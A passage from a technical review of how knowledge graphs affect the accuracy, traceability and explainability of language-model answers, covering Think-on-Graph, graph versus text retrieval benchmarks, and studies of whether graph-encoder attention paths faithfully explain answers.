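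With GPT-4, ToG scored 82.6% on WebQSP, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a graph. On CWQ, it scored either 67.6% or 69.5%, compared with 46.0% without a graph. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which of these two scores belongs to ToG and which to a variant that saves computation by pruning entities at random. ToG set new records on six of nine datasets without extra training, which helps explain its influence.

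Sun and colleagues say that explicit, editable paths make the model's reasoning more explainable. They claim that these paths provide "knowledge traceability", which means that people can follow an answer back through its path, and "knowledge correctability", which means that they can fix a wrong triple they find there. But in their view, methods that embed the graph in the network during training sacrifice the graph's explainability.

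The ToG paper demonstrates both benefits with a single worked example. The question is which stadium hosts spring training for the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. ToG answered "Bright House Field", and its path runs from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies to that stadium. The last triple was out of date, because the stadium had since been renamed Spectrum Field. A user who sees the path can spot the old name, have it corrected and ask again.

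The example is more informative than Sun and colleagues make it, because their appendix also gives the language model's answer without the graph, "Spectrum Field". The outdated triple seems to have turned a right answer into a wrong one. That is good evidence that the path influenced this answer, since the model gave the graph's answer instead of the one from its own memory. The example also shows that correction by hand only works if someone knows the right value. By 2023 the stadium had been renamed again, to BayCare Ballpark, so the corrected triple was out of date as well.

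Other figures in the appendix show that the paths don't fully explain some correct answers. Sun and colleagues examined what the correct answers in three datasets were based on. Roughly 20% relied only on the model's own knowledge, so the path explains nothing about them, and around 7% combined that knowledge with a path. Sun and colleagues consider this use of the model's knowledge an advantage because it lets the system cope with gaps in the graph. In one of their examples, the graph has no triple for the majority party in Australia's government. ToG finds that Anthony Albanese is the prime minister, and the model supplies his party from memory. This is a sensible way to answer the question, but the path doesn't include the step that produces the answer.

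Sun and colleagues also compared ToG's paths with the benchmark's reference paths. Among correct answers, about 30% had paths identical to the reference, and about 21% had paths that didn't overlap with it at all. They interpret the non-overlapping paths as new routes through the graph, and some surely are. In other cases, the model may have answered from its training while the search returned an irrelevant path. Only a perturbation test, which changes or removes part of the graph, could distinguish the two, and other researchers have since run such tests on ToG.

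### The argument from correctability

These demonstrations may be thin, but the argument behind them is strong. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer because a fact in its graph is wrong. At ToG's default settings, the answer rests on at most three paths of three triples each, so a reader has at most nine facts to check. Once the reader finds the wrong fact, they can correct it by changing a single entry, and every system that uses the graph then has the new value. Liu and colleagues make the same point when they describe their store of facts as both "human-readable" and "human-writable" memory.

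A fact in a model's weights has neither property. Pan and colleagues point out that a model trained on graph facts must be retrained before it can take in a change to them. Training RoG took 38 hours on two graphics processors, even with a small model. Researchers can try to suppress the neurons associated with a fact, but that is a laboratory procedure and much less direct than replacing a name in a database.

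The argument is mainly about control, but it also bears on interpretability, because correcting a triple and asking again is a perturbation test, even if the person doing it only wants the right answer. Researchers can therefore test whether a system is correctable.

How often editing the graph changes the answer depends on the design, as in the Vienna example. It does so most reliably when a database computes the answer by running a generated query. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be more interpretable than those that leave the answer to a language model, but object that the queries often fail to run. When ToG has fallen back on the model's own knowledge, editing the graph won't change the answer unless the new facts help the search succeed.

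Correcting the graph also repairs only facts. In the Poe example, every triple could be true, including the one about his birthplace, and the plan would still be wrong. A readable plan helps because a user might notice the error, but the planner's mistake is in its weights, and editing the graph won't directly remove it.

Much of this would also apply to text. Someone who finds a mistake in a cited Wikipedia article can correct it, and a RAG system that fetches the article will then supply the new version. A graph is more precise, because a triple states one fact in one place, whereas an article may repeat the fact in its title, opening and a caption, a problem Abbas and colleagues encountered. But this is only a difference of degree, since a graph may also record Curie's birthplace, country of birth and nationality separately. Correctability is a strong argument for keeping facts outside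 the model in an editable form, but a weaker one for preferring a graph to text. Neither the RoG paper nor the ToG paper measures how quickly people find a wrong triple, or whether they find it faster than a wrong sentence.

### How people rate graph-based explanations

Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, did ask people. In their factory setting, a robot arm places screws into holes at various angles, and a machine-learning model uses the shape of the screw and the state of the arm to predict whether each placement will succeed. Their graph describes such models, including their training data, their tasks and explanations of their results. Some of these explanations use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs and are hard for non-specialists to read.

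A language model, GPT-4o, turns this material into plain answers. It picks the relevant part of the graph, requests more entries until it has enough or nothing new turns up, and then writes its reply. When asked, for example, which tasks a particular dataset influences, the system correctly replied that it influences only the placing of screws. Bayer and colleagues had the model explore the graph step by step, as in ToG, and avoided database queries because they saw them as a further source of error.

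Twenty people with professional experience in AI each rated eight answers intended for a developer and eight intended for a factory worker. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and understandability, on structure, and on length. They gave middling to high scores for helpfulness and understandability. Ratings were slightly higher and more uniform for the developer's answers. For the worker's answers, ratings of length fell as the questions became more complex. Bayer and colleagues checked how consistently participants had used the scales, and found one question in each role that participants seemed to interpret differently.

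These ratings are evidence that a language model can use a graph to write explanations that specialists find reasonably clear. They have little bearing on whether the graph makes the language model interpretable, because GPT-4o was explaining a different model, the one that predicted the screws. The graph made it no easier to see how GPT-4o chose its entries and composed its answers. The participants also didn't have to judge whether the answers were correct, because the researchers had checked the facts beforehand so that the ratings would reflect only the presentation.

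It has gaps even as a study of presentation. Bayer and colleagues describe no comparison condition, such as the same questions answered without a graph, or the original Shapley values on their own. So we can't tell how much of the score came from the graph and how much from GPT-4o's fluent writing. And if the worker's answers are meant for people on a factory floor, AI professionals may be poor judges of them. Raman and colleagues also collected human ratings, but of the paths that a graph encoder highlights.

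Ratings of clarity measure plausibility at best. A more useful experiment would show three groups of people the same answers, some of them wrong, with a graph path, a text citation or nothing attached. Comparing how many wrong answers each group caught would show whether paths help people check a model's work, and whether they help more than citations do. Researchers could then change a triple in the graph and ask each group to predict the model's new answer, to test whether paths help people understand the model. If the paths were only plausible stories, people who had seen them would have no reason to predict better than those who had seen nothing.

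## How much more accurate do answers become when a graph is added?

A graph usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but the size of the gain depends on what the model can already recall and what else it can search. In a 2026 test on public question sets, adding graphs raised the scores of two strong models by 4 to 15 percentage points compared with answering from memory. A model that can already search ordinary text gains less, and on simple questions it may gain nothing. The largest gains come from facts the model can't have learned in training, but a plain document can work just as well as a graph for those.

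### Recent models with and without a graph

In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on WebQSP and CWQ, the Freebase question sets on which RoG was also evaluated. Each model answered from memory, with ToG, and with XoG, their own system. Like ToG, XoG searches the graph step by step, but it can also guess at missing links. They repeated the test after deleting a random 40% of the triples on the paths to the answers. The scores are Hits@1.

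| Set-up | WebQSP | CWQ | WebQSP, damaged graph | CWQ, damaged graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 79.1% | 74.0% | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with ToG | 86.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with XoG | 87.3% | 80.5% | 83.8% | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 80.7% | 62.8% | 80.7% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with ToG | 85.8% | 72.6% | 78.6% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with XoG | 89.2% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 68.8% |

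With the complete graph, every combination beat the model alone. But newer models also recall more on their own. GPT-5.5 without a graph scores 74.0% on CWQ, higher than the 71.0% El Khatib and Difallah list for GPT-4 with ToG. The graph systems also call the model many times per question, so some of their advantage may come from the extra computation.

A bigger problem is that many of the reference answers are wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked over 1,000 questions from 16 sets by hand and judged only 57% correct on average, with 52% for WebQSP and 49% for CWQ. One WebQSP question asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the reference answer is "2005". Others have no definite answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with kids. A system that scores 89% on WebQSP must be matching many faulty reference answers.

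Some of these faults probably favour the graph. WebQSP's answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Freebase shut down that year, so a system that looks up the answer there will probably find Humala, while a model that names a later president is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how much of the graph's advantage comes from outdated answers like this. FreeBaseQA, the cleanest set in their audit, leaves little for a graph to improve, because GPT-4o got 90% of its questions right without one.

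Zhang and colleagues therefore built a new set of 10,787 questions from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 wrote each question from a small subgraph, and they kept only the questions for which a database query returned the same answer. In a hand check of 300 questions, 96% were correct. On this set, GPT-4o scored 54.2% alone and between 59.0% and 60.2% with three graph systems, including ToG. When they gave it exactly the triples behind each question, it scored 84.9%. Llama 2 (7B), a much weaker model, scored 12.3% alone, 27.3% with RoG and 73.8% with the right triples.

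So the models could use the facts well enough, but the graph systems mostly failed to find them. With these systems, GPT-4o gained about 6 of a possible 31 points. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without a graph added almost 3 points, although GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage on questions it had written.

### Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

None of these experiments included text retrieval, which most people would use if they didn't have a graph. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared text retrieval with graph-based retrieval on ordinary documents. GPT-4o-mini built graphs from the documents, and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions using what each method retrieved. The test sets included Natural Questions, which contains real search queries mostly answerable from one passage, and HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, which require facts from several.

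| What the model received | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5% |
| Facts and short reports about related entities (Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search) | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% |
| Passages chosen with the help of a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% |

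Plain text gave more accurate answers on the simple questions, and the better graph systems were 2 to 3 points more accurate on the others. Using triples alone, the easiest evidence for a reader to check, gave far less accurate answers than anything else, mainly because the triples often didn't contain the answer. On HotpotQA, the correct answer appeared in the retrieved passages for 89% of questions, but in the retrieved triples for only 39%. Han and colleagues did not test the model without retrieval, so we can't tell from their results how much either method improved on answers from the model's memory.

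Prompt length explains much of the remaining gap. On MultiHop-RAG, Microsoft's graph system put about 9,800 tokens of retrieved material in the prompt, compared with 3,600 for text retrieval. Han and colleagues repeated the test with the larger Llama 3.1 70B and gave text retrieval a similar number of tokens to the graph system. Text retrieval's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, almost the same as the graph system's 71.2%. The graph system still did better on questions about the order of events, scoring 49% against 44%.

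Some MultiHop-RAG questions have no answer in the documents, and a well-grounded model should reply that it lacks the information. The 8B model did so 96% of the time with text passages, 80% with Microsoft's local search, and 19% with the same system's global search, which retrieves only broad summaries. A method can therefore raise the overall score while making the model more likely to answer without support.

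Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, sorted questions by difficulty and tested seven graph systems with GPT-4o-mini. On a collection of old novels, text retrieval scored 60.9% for simple facts and HippoRAG2, the strongest graph system overall, scored 60.1%. HippoRAG2 led 53.4% to 42.9% on questions that connect facts from different places, and 64.1% to 51.3% on summaries. On medical guidelines, its lead on connecting facts shrank to about 3 points, and it was slightly behind on summaries. Two of the seven graph systems did worse than text retrieval even on the questions that connect facts in the novels.

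The questions may suit graphs because Xiang and colleagues wrote them from structures of entities and relations extracted from the documents. A hard question in their set is therefore partly one that follows a chain of extracted relations. But the general pattern agrees with Han and colleagues. Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, put the dividing line at about three hops. Their system uses ordinary text retrieval for easier questions, and uses the graph when a question looks harder or the first answer has low confidence.

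In several of the systems that do well, the graph serves mainly as an index for finding text. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) describes a system for long documents that uses both passages and graph paths. Removing the passages cut its accuracy from 90.1% to 58.2%, while removing the paths cut it only to 87.9%. On questions for which the system had chosen to use paths, removing them had a somewhat larger effect, lowering accuracy from 94.1% to 89.7%. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that effective graph retrieval doesn't need extracted relations. A graph without named relations contains no triples, so it can improve accuracy without giving users any facts they can read.

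### Facts the model could not have known

If a graph helps by supplying missing facts, it should help most when those facts were absent from the model's training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this in medicine. Both work for the company that makes the graph database they used, so their negative results, at least, run against their commercial interest.

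The first experiments used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. In one set-up, the model received triples close to the question. In another, GPT-4.1 wrote database queries and passed the results to the model. Neither set-up helped. Across four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano (71.3% alone) to GPT-5.2 (92.7% alone), adding the graph changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. An earlier eight-question pilot had suggested that the graph helped weak models a lot and hurt strong ones, but this pattern disappeared in the full test.

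Next they filled a graph with fictional drugs and diseases. Without access to the graph, the models scored 21% to 23%, about what they would get by guessing among four options. When they could query it, they scored 98.7% to 100%. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru mixed 80 invented facts with 24 textbook ones, the graph raised accuracy by 68 to 78 percentage points on the invented facts but added nothing on the textbook facts.

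Accuracy rose because the model was given the fact, and a graph was only one way to supply it. In another test, with 40 invented facts, a model that read them in an ordinary document also scored 100%. The graph was cheaper there because a program could answer repeat questions from it without calling the model again.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only with facts a model can't recall or infer. Their results on invented facts are good evidence that a graph helps in such cases, but the evidence that it doesn't help in others is weaker. The models already scored 100% on the textbook facts, so a graph couldn't have raised their scores. On MedQA the margins of error were 4 to 7 points, wide enough to hide a gain like the one Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Although 82% of the MedQA queries returned something, it may not have been what the model needed. A question that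 describes a patient may call for a diagnosis, which isn't stored in any one triple.

Other results suggest that graphs can help with public facts too. Models scored higher with Freebase and Wikidata, even though both are public. Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that graph tools can halve hallucinated answers to complex questions about Wikipedia, which models have certainly seen. Models don't always recall the facts they have stored, and may miss some when a question needs many.

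Models can also answer some questions about facts newer than their training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs approved in the US in 2026, most of them too recent for the models' training data, and the models got about 84% right without the graph. Drug names follow conventions, so a name ending in "-penem" suggests an antibiotic. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name doesn't suggest its use. The models connected it to the disease in one of 12 attempts without the graph, but answered correctly with it.

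For these reasons, a high score is weak evidence of good retrieval. *Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025) uses the term "knowledge leaking" for cases where a model answers test questions from memory but the evaluation attributes the answers to the retrieval system. It addresses this with a separate test in which the model must decline to answer unless the retrieved material is sufficient.

### When the graph has gaps or errors

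Every graph is incomplete, and an incomplete graph can be worse than none. When El Khatib and Difallah deleted parts of the graph at random, Claude with ToG scored 78.6% on WebQSP, 2 points below Claude alone. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower with ToG than without it. On CWQ, where recall is harder, ToG still helped Claude but no longer made much difference to GPT-5.5. El Khatib and Difallah acknowledge that random deletion only roughly imitates real gaps, which cluster around obscure entities.

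XoG held up better because it fills gaps in the graph. It learns statistical patterns from the remaining triples, uses them to rank entities that might complete a missing link, and lets the language model choose among them. If the triple linking Warsaw to Poland were missing, XoG might infer it from the way other cities connect to countries. This recovers accuracy but makes answers somewhat less traceable, since a reader wouldn't find the inferred triple in the graph.

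Graphs that a model builds from text have more basic faults. In the graphs that Han and colleagues built, only about 66% of the correct answers existed as entities, so searching the triples could not have found the rest. Gao and Metaxas show how links between related facts can be missing, using an article on the life cycle of butterflies. Microsoft's GraphRAG turned the article into a graph with separate entities for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". A search that starts at one of them may never reach a fact attached to another. Merging them would cause a different error, because the graph would then attribute egg-laying to butterflies in general. An older extraction tool, OpenIE, produced "They" and "Next time" as entities.

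Using a better model to build the graph can make answers more accurate, but not with every answering model. When Han and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the builder, accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2% to 75.1% with Llama 3.1 70B as the answering model, but didn't improve with the 8B model. Both answering models became less likely to respond that the documents held no answer when that was the case.

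### Right answers without traceable evidence

Graph systems often produce long summaries that have no single correct answer, so researchers ask another language model to pick the better of two. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), such comparisons never check whether the retrieved subgraph contained the facts needed. The verdicts can also depend on the order in which the answers are shown. In Han and colleagues' test on meeting summaries, GPT-4o judged the graph-based summary more comprehensive than the text-based one 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. The questions may also be flawed. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) examined questions that a model had written from summaries of a dataset. For over half of them, a second model rated the relevance of the retrieved material at 0 or 1 out of 5.

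A correct result can come with incomplete evidence. In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) audited a system that computes findings about company shares from a graph and attaches the supporting figures. In 2 of 21 findings, the attached evidence left out trading volumes that the result depended on. The graph contained those figures, so the findings were sound, but a reader couldn't have confirmed them from the explanation alone.

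Nasir and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ahmad and Khan, *Evaluating GraphRAG for traceable and interpretable question answering* (2026), that separates accuracy from traceability more directly. Ahmad and Khan scored answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. When they removed graph retrieval, these scores held up, but the traceable evidence disappeared. The scores were also only weakly related to how well the graph supported the answers. Word overlap is a crude measure of accuracy, especially for longer answers, where changing one name can make a sentence false but barely affect the score. The experiment therefore shows that answers can lose their traceable evidence without a clear drop in these scores, but it doesn't show that the answers stayed equally correct.

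## When the graph is encoded inside the model, do the highlighted paths explain the answer?

In the systems that researchers have tested, the highlighted paths usually don't explain the answer. Some graph-augmented models use a graph encoder that gives each path a weight, so their designers can display the path with the highest weight beside every answer. Between 2020 and 2024, several teams altered the graphs behind such models or cut the encoder off from the text, and found that the displayed path often had little to do with the answer. Those experiments used language models with a few hundred million parameters at most, and nobody seems to have repeated them exactly on recent models. The closest experiments on larger models, from 2026, mostly produced similar results.

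### How a graph encoder produces a highlighted path

Most of the early tests used two sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge and has five choices per question, while OpenBookQA covers elementary science and has four. Both tests use ConceptNet as the graph, a large collection of common-sense triples such as (child, at location, classroom). In one CommonsenseQA question, James chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal, and the model has to pick the type he chose instead. The ConceptNet triple (print, antonym, handwritten) helps with this question.

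The system considers one choice at a time. It finds the concepts that the question and the choice mention, and takes the subgraph that connects them. A text encoder, which is a language model that produces a vector instead of writing an answer, turns the question and the choice into a text vector t. The graph encoder turns the subgraph into a graph vector g. A small network f takes the two vectors joined end to end and computes a score:

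score(question, choice) = f(t, g)

The system answers with the highest-scoring choice. In path-based models, the graph vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the individual paths:

g = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the vector for the first path and a₁ is its attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model computes new ones for each question. If the path from "print" to "handwritten" gets a weight of 0.7, that path looks like the reason for the answer.

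But an attention weight only measures how much of a path's vector goes into g. It doesn't show what that vector encodes, which may differ from what a person reads in the path. It doesn't show how much f relies on g either, since f also receives t and could score the choices from the text alone.

Designers still use attention this way. *Question-Aware Knowledge Graph Prompting for Enhancing Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes an encoder that weighs neighbouring entities by their relevance to the question and passes the result to a large language model.

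### Scrambling every triple

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether these models depend on the meaning of the graph. They trained each model with the ordinary graph, froze its weights, changed the whole graph and tested the model again. Four of their perturbations were simple:

- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen triples.
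- **Relation replacement** gives a triple whichever relation makes it least plausible, according to a separate scoring model.
- **Edge rewiring** replaces a triple's object with an entity that has no link to its subject.
- **Edge deletion** removes triples until only ten remain.

The fifth uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The agent picks an entity, then one of its triples, then a new relation for that triple from a shortlist of the least plausible ones. Its reward is higher when the frozen model's answers stay close to the correct ones. In effect, it searches for a graph that makes no sense to people but still lets the model answer correctly. For the question about the cards, it produced the triple (print, not desires, handwritten).

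The table gives the accuracy of MHGRN, a well-known path-based model, averaged over three runs.

| What MHGRN received | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original graph | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Edges rewired | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten triples deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the trained agent | 55.5% | 67.7% |
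| Graph vector set to zero | 54.0% | 66.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, each simple perturbation eliminated the gain from the graph, so MHGRN was relying on something in the relations and connections. But with the agent's graph, MHGRN kept 2.1 points of the 3.8-point gain, even though the agent had changed the relations throughout. The scoring model gave that graph's triples an average plausibility of 0.31, compared with 0.94 for the original.

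The agent's reward depended on the correct answers, so it may have found relations that happen to push MHGRN towards them. Its success shows that a graph can raise a model's accuracy even when no person would accept its contents as reasons. This may not hold for every nonsensical graph, and the simple perturbations suggest that it doesn't.

On OpenBookQA, altering the graph made little difference. Cutting it down to ten triples lowered the score by 0.4 points. Even with the graph vector set to zero, the model kept 4.4 of the 6 points it had gained, so most of that gain can't have come from facts retrieved from the graph while answering. Training alongside a graph encoder may have improved the rest of the model, but Raman and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

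Setting the graph vector to zero lowered scores by 3.2 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, so the model did use the vector. But much of the vector's benefit did not depend on the meaning people read in the triples. The experiment does not show whether any particular path caused a particular answer, because it changed the whole graph rather than removing only the highlighted path.

Raman and colleagues found a similar pattern in two recommendation systems, which use a graph of items to suggest music or films and contain no language model. On the film data, RippleNet scored 97.5 with the graph and 91.3 without it, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. It still scored 97.5 after the researchers replaced every relation with an implausible one, but 93.4 after they rewired the connections between items. Its score therefore depended on which items were connected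 and hardly at all on what the connections were called. The other system, KGCN, lost less than half a point even from rewiring. On the music data, changing the relations gave much the same result.

### What people made of the paths

These paths also mostly failed to convince people, which even an unfaithful path can do. Raman and colleagues sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, took its highest-weighted path for each answer choice, and asked three people to rate the paths for "readability" (whether the path made sense) and "usability" (whether it was relevant to the question and the choice). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

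| Graph | Readability, CommonsenseQA | Usability, CommonsenseQA | Readability, OpenBookQA | Usability, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Altered by the agent | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

People found the original paths almost useless, and on CommonsenseQA they rated the nonsensical ones slightly higher for usability. The model had answered all of these questions correctly, so the paths didn't show the raters whatever it got from the graph.

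The study is too small and noisy to support much more than that. The raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated a path for every choice, including the wrong ones, which are unlikely to have paths that seem relevant. Those paths would lower the average even if the paths for the correct answers were good. The paper also gives a usability rating of 2.0 for the path from "print" to "handwritten", which doesn't fit the stated scale, so the team presumably collected ratings on a longer scale and converted them.

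### A model that only counts edges

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suggested that the encoders were doing little more than counting, which could explain how a graph helps a model that doesn't depend on the graph's meaning. They pruned three encoders, KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, by removing the weights each could do without, and the pruned models were as accurate as the originals. In all three, the layers that process the initial vectors for concepts were dispensable, although those vectors are what distinguish "handwritten" from "classroom" inside the encoder. The part that encodes the types of edges was much harder to prune.

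So they built a far simpler encoder, the Graph Soft Counter. It assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1, based only on the edge's relation and the roles of the two entities it connects, such as whether each comes from the question or the answer choice. It then adds up these numbers across the graph. The counter has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph encoder. All the models below use the same text encoder, RoBERTa-large.

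| Graph encoder | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.5% | 70.3% |

An even cruder version, which counted the edges of each type and fed the totals to a small network, reached 74.1% on CommonsenseQA. The soft counter also worked best when its subgraph contained only entities that the question and the answer choice mention, so it gained nothing from longer chains of facts.

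Counting can work on a multiple-choice test because the right answer tends to have more links to the question, or more informative ones, than the wrong answers do. CommonsenseQA may be especially easy to answer by counting because its creators built its questions from ConceptNet. Outside such tests, counting would often fail. For example, an edge counter could not distinguish (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) from (Marie Curie, born in, Vienna) if both cities had the same role in the question.

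The success of a counter shows that these tests require nothing more than counting, so high scores on them are no evidence of multi-step reasoning. It doesn't prove that MHGRN and QA-GNN count, but counting would fit the results from CommonsenseQA. Random changes to relations would scramble the counts, while a trained agent could look for implausible relations that the model happens to count the same way as the originals.

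Wang and colleagues describe their counter as interpretable, which is true of the graph's part. The counter adds a graph score to a separate text score, which remains opaque, so anyone can see exactly how much the graph contributed to an answer and which edges contributed most. This is a faithful account of the graph's contribution, but "these concepts have more links" is a much less informative reason than a highlighted path seems to give.

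### Reasoning that a path leaves out

Even if the graph encoder did follow paths as people do, those paths could explain only its own contribution to the answer. In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) point out that the text vector goes straight into the scoring function f. The text encoder is a pretrained language model that can answer many of the questions on its own, and a path taken from the graph encoder leaves out any reasoning the text encoder does. They conclude that models of this design can't give highly faithful graph explanations, however well the path is chosen.

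To measure the problem, they shuffled the subgraphs, pairing each question with a subgraph from a different question. If the graph encoder does most of the reasoning, accuracy should fall to chance. They also tried two repairs. The first removes the text vector from f, so that all information must pass through the graph encoder. The second also freezes the text encoder during training, so that it can't learn the task on its own. The results are averages over ten training runs.

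| Model | CommonsenseQA, own subgraphs | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, own subgraphs | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.3% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| QA-GNN, first repair | 64.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| QA-GNN, both repairs | 30.5% | 19.5% | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| MHGRN | 69.7% | 69.1% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| MHGRN, first repair | 24.7% | 19.6% | 42.6% | 32.0% |
| MHGRN, both repairs | 24.5% | 19.8% | 41.0% | 36.0% |

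In the original models, irrelevant subgraphs made no significant difference to accuracy. Aglionby and Teufel infer that the models relied mostly on the text encoder. However, they retrained the models for each condition, apparently with shuffled subgraphs in the training data as well, and a model that trains on irrelevant graphs will learn to ignore them. The result is good evidence that these models don't need the graph to reach their usual accuracy, but weaker evidence that a model trained on the right subgraphs makes no use of them.

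The repairs make the answers depend more on the graph. With both in place, QA-GNN's accuracy falls to about chance on either test when it is given the wrong subgraphs. (The paper gives chance as 25% for both tests, but CommonsenseQA has five choices, so chance there is 20%.) MHGRN needs only the first repair, because it uses the text vector mainly to weight the paths. QA-GNN adds the text vector to the graph as an extra entity, so information from the text encoder can still influence the answer through the graph encoder without appearing in any path.

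The repairs greatly reduce accuracy on CommonsenseQA. QA-GNN gets about 30% of questions right, less than half its original score, and MHGRN does little better than guessing. Aglionby and Teufel argue that faithful explanations are valuable enough to developers to justify some loss, but they leave open how to keep accuracy reasonable. They also warn that fixing the architecture isn't enough, because attention weights may still misrepresent what happens inside the graph encoder. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, found that other existing ways of picking out a subgraph were also often unfaithful, even for graph networks with no language model attached.

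### Training the graph encoder to give the same answer

Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, tried to make the graph encoder matter without losing accuracy. They first measured how well it could stand in for the whole model. They disconnected the text encoder from a trained model, with no further training, and compared the answers before and after:

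fidelity = questions on which both versions choose the same answer / all questions

A fidelity of 100% would mean the graph side alone always reproduces the full model's choice. The three models tested had fidelities between 40% and 51% on CommonsenseQA, where two versions choosing at random would agree about 20% of the time.

Their remedy changes the training. The usual objective rewards only correct answers, and they added a penalty for disagreement:

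total loss = answer loss + λ × divergence

The divergence is zero when the full model and the disconnected version give every choice the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number λ sets how much this agreement counts relative to getting the answer right.

| Model and test | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
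| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 39.8% | 98.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 40.7% | 98.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 51.0% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 45.5% | 98.0% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 62.7% | 99.6% | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 73.0% | 97.4% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

Fidelity rose to at least 95% everywhere and only one accuracy score fell, which appears to solve the problem that Aglionby and Teufel left open. But fidelity here measures only whether the graph side and the full model give the same answer, and they could reach it in different ways. The penalty trains the graph side to match the full model, which it could do by reproducing the text encoder's choices. The full model also still receives the text vector. A path from the aligned graph encoder may therefore explain how that encoder would have reached the answer,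 while the full model reached it from the text.

Zhai and colleagues have better evidence from a second test, which removes the highlighted parts of the graph. They masked entities in order of attention weight and measured the change in accuracy. Masking about a tenth of the entities barely affected the original QA-GNN, which suggests that its attention weights did not identify entities it needed. The aligned version's accuracy fell by around 10%, and it fell faster when they masked the entities with the largest weights than when they masked entities at random. So in the aligned model, attention does help to identify entities that matter to the answer. The test doesn't show whether the model uses the relations between those entities as a displayed path implies, and Raman and colleagues' perturbations would be a natural way to find out. Zhai and colleagues leave human evaluation of the explanations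 to future work.

### Newer and larger models

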